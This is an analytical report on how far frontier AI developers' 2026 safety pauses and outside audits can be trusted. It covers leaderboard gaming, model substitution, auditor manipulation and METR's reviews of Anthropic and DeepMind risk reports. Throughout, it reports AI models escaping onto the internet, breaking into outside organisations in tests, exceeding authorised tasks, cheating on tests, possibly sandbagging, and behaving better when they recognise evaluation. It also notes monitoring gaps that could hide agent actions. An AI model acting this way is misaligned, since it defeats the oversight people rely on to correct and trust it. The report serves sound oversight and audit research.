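The best evidence in the developers' favour is that they stopped valuable work several times in 2026 although no regulator had ordered them to.

| When | What the company did | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused a type of training for models it planned to release | The break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability | Two weeks |
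| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | The discovery that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model's escape onto the internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | No new date announced at the time |
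| November | Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these decisions brought significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold beyond the two weeks. Under its new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This gives some employees a limited power to stop work, although only the company can tell whether they use it.

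Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for a model with critical capabilities, and in August the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might be one. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman presented the pause as keeping a commitment to intervene when capabilities outpaced safety. But the break-in at Hugging Face had become public a month earlier, so either the rule or the incident could explain the decision to pause.

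### Commitment or reaction

Outsiders learn little from a pause that follows a public incident, because almost any company would pause while customers and legislators are watching. Suppose, as an invented example, that outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be committed to safety or opportunistic. If a committed developer pauses after 90 per cent of incidents and an opportunistic one after 80 per cent, a pause should raise the probability that the developer is committed from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. If the only warning is a failed internal test, a committed developer might pause 60 per cent of the time and an opportunistic one 5 per cent. A pause would then raise the probability to 92 per cent.

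The first three pauses in the table followed incidents. The shelved release is better evidence because it followed OpenAI's own tests, according to the Wall Street Journal. Even so, OpenAI shelved it only days after a model had escaped, and the company had commercial reasons to hold back a model that exceeded its instructions. Few businesses would trust such a model with their systems, and OpenAI could be liable for what it did. A harder test would be a model that worked perfectly for its buyers but put other people at risk.

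If Anthropic's account is right, its November delay counts as a pause without an incident. But the company was under strong public pressure that month. It sold shares to the public for the first time, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* describes more than 100 demonstrators outside its headquarters. A group led by the Center for AI Safety accused the company of using an image of safety to attract investors and employees, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos* (roughly, "Anthropic pushes self-improving AI amid warnings of catastrophic risk").

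The critics may be right that safety helps Anthropic recruit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says openly that many employees joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that this pushes rivals to copy it. That motive doesn't make a delay worthless, because a company that would lose staff by breaking its word has a reason to keep it, at least until the staff have more to lose by leaving.

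Public pressure can also make developers usefully cautious without making their promises credible. If developers pause only when people are watching, they will not pause when attention moves elsewhere or when the public has not noticed the danger. An outside review body would matter most at those times.

OpenAI did not need any outsider to agree that it was safe to resume training on 1 October. Teams of its own AI agents had first tried to break out of the new system, and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. It announced the restart three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in an earlier pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected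 its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that developers name the person who can stop a system and show that this person has used the power or tested it in front of independent observers. Until then, they argue, the power is "a claim, not a fact". They warn against simply counting stops and think it is more informative to count the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. This count would reveal influence short of a veto, though a company could inflate it with trivial changes.

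Developers could provide better evidence by writing down the trigger for a pause in advance and giving an outside body a dated record of every time a model met it. The record would have to include the times the company did not pause, because five pauses are stronger evidence if the trigger was met five times than if it was met fifty times. The pauses with a stated length lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, which is short enough for a leading company to keep its lead, while Anthropic's original promise had no time limit. The most convincing case would be a developer that continued to withhold a profitable model after a rival had released a similar one and press coverage had faded.

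## Experiments on AI audits in which the owner controls the model or data

A developer that promises to pause if its model fails a test usually runs the test itself, and an outside reviewer who repeats the test often depends on the developer to supply the model. Researchers have measured how much this control can distort results, but they have mostly studied public rankings, small decision-making models and paid access to language models rather than safety reviews at frontier developers.

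### Choosing the best of many private versions

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores, which developers advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

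A score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so the best of many scores is usually too high. If each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points above its true score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to the real site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

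In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the identical copies have overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them is what chance would produce. LMArena estimates that picking the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points once each has 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as people cast new votes after the release. The two sides agree more than they seem to, because extra votes shrink the margin of error and so reduce what a developer can gain by picking the luckiest version. The study's simulation is weaker evidence than its live test. The study gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another, and LMArena says the assumed spread of scores was arbitrary. Most of the study's researchers also work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the site.

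New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove real differences between versions. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best version is useful, which is reasonable for a ranking of what people like. Picking the best-scoring version is more dangerous in a safety review, because a developer that tests 27 versions and submits the one that passes may have picked the one whose faults the test misses.

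The policy LMArena (2025) published that September still lets developers test several versions privately, but a released model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. Waiting for new votes serves the same purpose as choosing a safety test's questions only after the developer has submitted a version it can no longer change. But the policy does not make public how many versions the developer tried and dropped.

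### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of one model on the same number of examples but varied how many came from Chatbot Arena. They then compared the copies with a rival model on 500 difficult questions from the site and gave the copies a separate test of general knowledge.

| Share of training examples from Chatbot Arena | Wins against the rival on the site's questions | General knowledge score |
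|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge declined slightly. A test score can therefore rise sharply without a general improvement. But an AI model judged these answers, so, as LMArena points out, the experiment does not show how much the copies would have gained with human voters. Using new questions only partly solves the problem, because people ask the same questions again. About 7 per cent of the questions that Cohere's models received from the site in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

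A safety test could mislead in the same way even if nobody intended it to. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain dangerous requests and then tests it on similar ones, the model may do well on the test and still help a customer who phrases a dangerous request in an unfamiliar way.

### Checking that the model is the right one

A reviewer's findings apply to the model it tested, which may not be the one customers use. In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 with a Chatbot Arena score from a version it had adapted for conversation, not the version it released.

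In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the tester sends the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then uses a statistical test to check whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with others. It mainly considers a provider that saves money by serving a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely.

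| Method | What Cai and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's writing style | About 50% accuracy in telling an original from its compressed version, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It may name its family and developer, but gives reliable answers about size or compression less than 5% of the time |
| Compare the two sets of answers statistically | No better than chance if the compressed version answers only one query in five |
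| Compare the probability the model gives each word | The most sensitive method, but many providers don't reveal enough of these figures |

The style classifier did much better in earlier work, with about 98 per cent accuracy, but there it had to distinguish entirely different models. A small change is harder to detect because honest providers' outputs also vary. When Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely word, no commercial service's output exactly matched that of a local copy on any of 100 queries, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

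Newer tests are better at distinguishing a substitution from this ordinary variation. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports a higher chance of detecting a partial substitution than earlier methods. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for the variation that legitimate settings and serving software cause. But these tests need a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which only the developer can supply unless the model is open for anyone to download.

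The highest measured rate of suspected model substitution comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 models offered by three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. A failed identity test does not prove substitution, and the results are not evidence of how developers run their own services. However, Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that had used resellers of this kind, so some published safety results may describe the wrong model.

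### Passing an audit without changing the service

Even if a reviewer queries the right company's service, the company may treat the reviewer differently from its customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta has a public library of advertisements that regulators can search for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scams it found, instead of screening all its advertisers.

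Researchers disagree about what an auditor can establish by querying a system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need at least this access, and that the answers are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This holds only if the system treats an auditor like any other user. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a company that shows the auditor a fair model and later switches to an unfair one. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one channel to the system cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness standard. The auditor's verdict then covers only the answers given through that channel, and customers may get different ones.

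*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an auditor would do better with its own data. Suppose an auditor checks whether a model treats two groups equally, and already knows the right answer to each question. A company that alters the model's answers to look fair will get more of them wrong, which may expose it. The paper proves that this check fails if the company knows the auditor's data, because the company can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

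Private data helped the auditor only partly. In experiments with American census records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers increased the number of questions from 100 to 5,000, the company could hide almost nothing on the easiest task, judging whether a person was smiling. On the other tasks it could still hide some unfairness, because honest models also made many mistakes and the auditor could not tell these from tampering.

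Godinot and colleagues try to prevent manipulation by hiding which questions the auditor will use. The company first answers a much larger set and gives the auditor a *digest*, a short code that would expose any later change to the answers. The auditor then retrieves a random selection of the answers, using encryption that hides the selection from the company. The auditor also includes a few check questions for which it already knows the model's true answers, perhaps because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer.

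The following figures come from applying the study's formulas to an audit of 400 people, half from each group, with five check questions. The company wants to hide one percentage point of unfairness and recognises one check question in five.

| | Company knows the 400 questions | 400 questions hidden among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it changes to be 95% sure of passing | 2 | About 220 |
| Chance that a check question exposes it | 2% | 37% |

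Much of this protection depends on the company wanting to be almost certain of passing. If it accepted roughly even odds, changing about 10 of the 2,000 answers would be enough, and the chance of exposure would fall back to 2 per cent. The penalty for failing the audit therefore matters as much as the encryption. In calculations based on real datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But where the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the data, that chance stayed very low even with 50 check questions.

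These experiments used small models that make yes-or-no decisions, and they assumed the company could recognise every audit question. A frontier model writes long, varied answers, which are harder to alter consistently but also harder to check. A safety reviewer may also be looking for one success at a dangerous task in thousands of attempts, and the company could hide it by changing that one answer.

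### What deeper access lets a reviewer check

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that rigorous audits require more than querying the model. Charnock and colleagues have since proposed three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information about it. The table gives examples of what each level could include.

| Level | What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer can check |
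|---|---|---|
| AL1, queries and basic information | The model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning or with safety filters off; a list of safeguards | Whether prompting brings out a dangerous ability, and how much the filters block |
| AL2, some internals and more information | Word probabilities, some internal signals and the ability to retrain the model; the developer's test methods and sample sizes | Whether the model has abilities that prompting missed, and whether the developer's tests were large enough |
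| AL3, full internals, documents and training data | Complete internal signals; full test reports and transcripts; a detailed breakdown of the training data | Whether the developer's summary matches the raw results, and whether the model had already seen the test questions |

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that auditors' access can change their conclusion. Researchers, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model with the hidden aim of doing whatever it had learned that automated graders reward, including things they reward by mistake. They then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could inspect its internals and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

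Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access, and they may have differed in skill. The training data contained documents describing the graders' errors, so a team that searched it could find strong clues that a real developer's data might not contain.

In a separate study, Zora Che and colleagues (2025) tested methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A small amount of retraining, sometimes only 16 steps, could undo their effects. A reviewer who could only query the model might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

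Deeper access also increases the risk that a reviewer leaks trade secrets or helps somebody copy the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can limit this risk by having reviewers work on site or through a controlled connection that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

### When the model recognises a test

The fairness experiments assume that a company gives auditors special answers. But a language model might behave differently for an auditor even if its developer is honest, because the model may detect that it is being tested.

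*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. It asked models to judge how likely each one was to be a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the correct one as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges and 50 per cent for guessing. Asking directly may make a model look for signs it would otherwise ignore, so the results measure what models can recognise when asked rather than how often they do so unprompted.

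Another measure counts how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it may be undergoing a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 58 per cent of Apollo Research's scenarios in 2025, but in only about 13 per cent of Anthropic's automated tests. The rate therefore depends heavily on how artificial the scenarios are. It may also understate how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

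A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a reviewer only if it changes the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low rates of deception in Apollo's tests, but Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo was concerned this might be partly because the model recognised the tests. When Anthropic weakened the internal signals associated with recognition, misbehaviour increased in some tests, which suggests that recognition had made the model behave better. An outsider who could only query the model could not have run this experiment.

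### Technical ways to limit the owner's control

A *cryptographic fingerprint*, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one number in a model changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the code. If a developer gives the reviewer a fingerprint before testing begins, the reviewer can tell if the developer later substitutes another file. If the developer had to register a fingerprint for every version it tested, the reviewer could also count the versions that failed.

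Programmers have used fingerprints for decades, and computing them takes very little processing power. But a fingerprint only identifies a file and doesn't prove that customers are using that file. It also changes with every routine update, so the reviewer needs a rule for which updates require a new review. The developer would have to register its filters and standing instructions as well, because these can change a model's behaviour without changing its file.

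*Held-out tests* are questions that the reviewer keeps secret so that nobody can train a model on them. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match a well-known public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models showed little or no drop. Held-out tests are already common in AI testing, but a reviewer who runs one through the developer's service reveals the questions to the developer. The reviewer must then write new questions or rely on the developer's promise not to keep the old ones.

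A reviewer can sample real usage records instead of running artificial tests. Financial auditors routinely check a random selection of invoices, and an AI reviewer could do the same with conversations between a model and its customers. If a model did something dangerous in one conversation in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. If it did so in one in a million, the reviewer would need three million records for the same chance.

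This method helps when a model can recognise tests, because the conversations are not tests. It works only after people have begun using the model, and the records contain private information. Developers already have automated tools for this, such as Anthropic's Clio, which summarises patterns across conversations so that staff need not read them individually. An outside reviewer would also have to make sure the developer had not left any conversations out of the records. The reviewer could use the model through ordinary accounts and later check that its own conversations appeared.

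*Secure computing* could show that a fingerprint belongs to the model that is actually running. Some modern chips have a protected area that the computer's operator cannot read or alter, and they can issue a signed statement of which program and model are running there. A reviewer could send this area encrypted test questions that the developer cannot read, and the developer would not have to give the reviewer a copy of the model.

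Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a small model running on a single chip. With 64 requests at once, the protected system produced about 3 per cent less text per second and took 16 per cent longer to begin answering. These figures may not apply to a frontier model, which runs across many chips. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to become easier to operate and more efficient for large computations before developers can rely on them widely. Secure computing also requires the reviewer to trust the chip maker, and the developer may be one of the chip maker's largest customers. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer would remove the need for that trust, but they still take far too much computing power for large language models.

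## Completed outside reviews of AI safety cases and risk reports

Some outside reviewers have gone beyond experiments to examine frontier developers' arguments that their models are safe enough. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, has done most of this work. It takes no payment for its reviews and relies on donations, but developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure model use, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In August 2026 METR reported having raised commitments of around $71 million in six months (METR's *Updates* (2026)), so it does not need developers' fees to survive. A developer could still decline to invite METR back, which would leave it with little beyond public information.

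### DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

A separate team reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to *scheme*, which here means causing severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as whether anyone is monitoring it.
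- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of them.

If both parts are true, the conclusion follows. A critic can challenge the first part by finding a way to cause severe harm without one of the abilities, or the second by showing that the tests could have missed those abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how the reviewers tried both.

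The team's six members had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which came to about four person-months for the whole team. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. They otherwise relied on published documents.

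The reviewers could not establish exactly what DeepMind was claiming, because its paper does not define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind describes it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and leaves society to decide which ones qualify. The reviewers reply that society has not decided, so DeepMind has to state what its own case covers. To continue, they chose their own threshold of a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

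The case applies to "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not say whether this meant use by its own researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A model with access to Android's code could do far more damage than one that only helps with experiments. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with memory and software tools. These additions might give it abilities that the tests did not measure.

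DeepMind supported the first part of its argument by comparing the model to an employee. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers answered with two accidents in which employees needed no stealth, only the authority to make a change, and the usual checks failed to catch the error. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

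Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike case meets it. DeepMind could also object that a saboteur, unlike a careless engineer, has to hide an intention. But getting one bad change past a colleague probably takes much less than the top human-level stealth that DeepMind assumed a saboteur would need. The reviewers found that this assumption rested on an intuitive analogy, without worked examples or formal analysis.

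The tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that matters for safety, that it lacks them in real use. One reason is that DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The case also may not stay valid for long. An assistant that understands its situation is a better product, so DeepMind is trying to build some of the abilities that the case depends on its model lacking. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observation would invalidate it.

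The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's safety argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak to justify a high-stakes decision, but they did not conclude that the model was dangerous. They could not tell whether the argument had informed the model's release or was a research exercise. They judged it by the standards for a release decision, which may be harsh on a research paper, and they praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do.

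The review appeared in April 2026, after Google had released the model in 2025, so it could not have affected that release. It also took longer than necessary. The reviewers noticed faults at the start and think that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing it.

### Anthropic's pilot report

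METR has had much closer contact with Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later take on, when the models were already on sale.

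METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. A small team read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and asked staff questions. METR also sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions while it reasoned. Such a penalty can teach a model to leave a plan to cheat out of its written reasoning without giving up the plan, so anyone monitoring the reasoning would miss it.

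Anthropic first said that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. This is the clearest case of an outside reviewer correcting something a developer believed about its own model. METR could hardly have found the error by querying the model, and it depended on Anthropic to investigate honestly and report the result.

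To reduce that dependence, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one and found no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify the company's estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer model.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, but readers who saw only the final version could not check whether METR had also become more lenient. For its next two reviews, METR addressed this by publishing both a review of the original report and a review of the revised one.

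### A survey of sixteen employees

METR next considered Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests for hidden goals, because the model might recognise them as tests. METR had further reason for doubt because it had caught the model cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, compared with 5 for the previous version, although it had not checked the two versions in the same way.

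Anthropic told METR privately that its experiment testing whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) nevertheless recommends that readers use its review of the original report.

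Anthropic based much of its case about the model's limits on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. Its reported result was that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could do this.

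In March METR understood that all five had changed their answers. While reviewing a second report that relied on the same survey, it learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The mistake affected one answer in 16 and may not matter much, but METR found it only during a second review, even though it had already criticised the evidence once.

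The survey had a more serious weakness, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45 per cent would tick the same box as someone who thought it was 1 per cent, so even 16 such answers could not establish that a risk was very low. Anthropic had also told the participants that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and it followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk.

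In May, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

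Public use is good evidence about what a model can do, since many people try to get the most out of it and tend to publicise striking successes. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, just as 30 years of successful flying did not establish that the Nimrod aircraft was safe.

A review body with a veto over releases would not have had this evidence. If it had seen only Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and put the burden of proof on the developer, it should have refused approval and asked for more evidence. METR's own tests might then have been enough to settle the matter.

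Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. METR describes the veto as part of a trial arrangement and wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future. Anthropic did not use the veto, and its only edit was to have METR reword one minor point in March to reveal less about how the model was trained. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never appeared.

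### Four developers at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR did not need their approval to publish it. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and gave METR confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what confidential information METR could disclose. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication and made small corrections in response to their comments.

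METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected them to become considerably more capable of this within months. METR was making its own assessment, so it had no developer's verdict to accept or reject. The public report was not designed for comparing the companies.

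METR is unusually frank about its concessions. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information. If a fifth company had joined, received an alarming private report and withdrawn, readers would have seen the same list of four participants. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not think central, and it challenged redactions only when they seemed important. It acknowledges that needing good relationships with the companies influenced these choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

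Paying reviewers from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would not remove this pressure, because METR already takes no fee but wants to be invited back. A law that guaranteed access would address the problem more directly. However, four competing developers might not have volunteered for a first attempt without a way to withdraw quietly, and METR had more editorial independence than in its earlier evaluations.

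### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face was the shortest of these projects. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first gave the three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Their 18 person-days there were less than a quarter of the time the DeepMind reviewers spent on a published paper.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the AI agents they used for much of the analysis often gave conclusions that were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out important details. A reviewer can check a random sample of the agents' conclusions by hand to show readers how much to trust the rest. The reviewer would also have to read a random sample of the raw material to find what the agents had missed.

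The researchers were investigating an incident and did not judge whether OpenAI's models were safe to release. OpenAI later chose METR as one of its longer-term assessors, on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised a rating for chemical and biological risks after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters. METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report, so its agreement in May offered no assurance about them. Readers who remembered only that METR had agreed with Anthropic could easily have missed that limit.

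Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed two sections anyway, the one on misalignment in October and the one on automated research in November.

In the automated research section, Anthropic had to judge how much AI was speeding up its own work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reports. This is the clearest statement in METR's published verdicts on Anthropic's risk reports that the company had understated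 a risk.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a larger investigation of the same question. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff had worked with Anthropic's data, including training records, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. They estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

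| Evidence on the speed-up | Result | METR's view or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, which combines many test scores | 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | May exaggerate, because it covers tasks that are easy to check |
| The technical report on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times | Lower because it left out newer, unreleased models |
| Informal staff polls | Employees felt up to 12 times as productive | Very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company |

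METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it was.

These figures do not directly contradict Anthropic's August claim, because METR compared the pace with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared it with work without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been 1.2. AI would then be making the work about 1.7 times as fast, leaving aside any help it already gave in the earlier period. METR's objection in its review is therefore better evidence that the August report understated the speed-up than a comparison of the two headline numbers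 is.

The public can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concedes that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if the danger is a race between developers, but it would also justify hiding the evidence on almost any question about what speeds up AI progress.

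METR had better access for this investigation than for its March review, when Anthropic withheld only five passages of its own report from the public. The better access and the increase in withheld material may be connected, because the closer a reviewer gets to the most sensitive evidence, the less of it a developer will want published. The public then has to trust the reviewer more, so it matters that METR disclosed its own doubts. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team, and METR changed its mind several times about what might slow progress down. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which would mean it was at least not confirming what it already believed.

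Anthropic let METR publish a finding that worried safety researchers, but it was not clearly bad for business. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that it is improving its products twice as fast as before. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a finding that threatened its revenue.

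METR's report may have led Anthropic to conclude that it had crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the report's findings meant Anthropic had already crossed it. Five days after publication, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had. But on the day of METR's report, McCandlish had already promised a separate company analysis that would cover this question, so Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion without METR.

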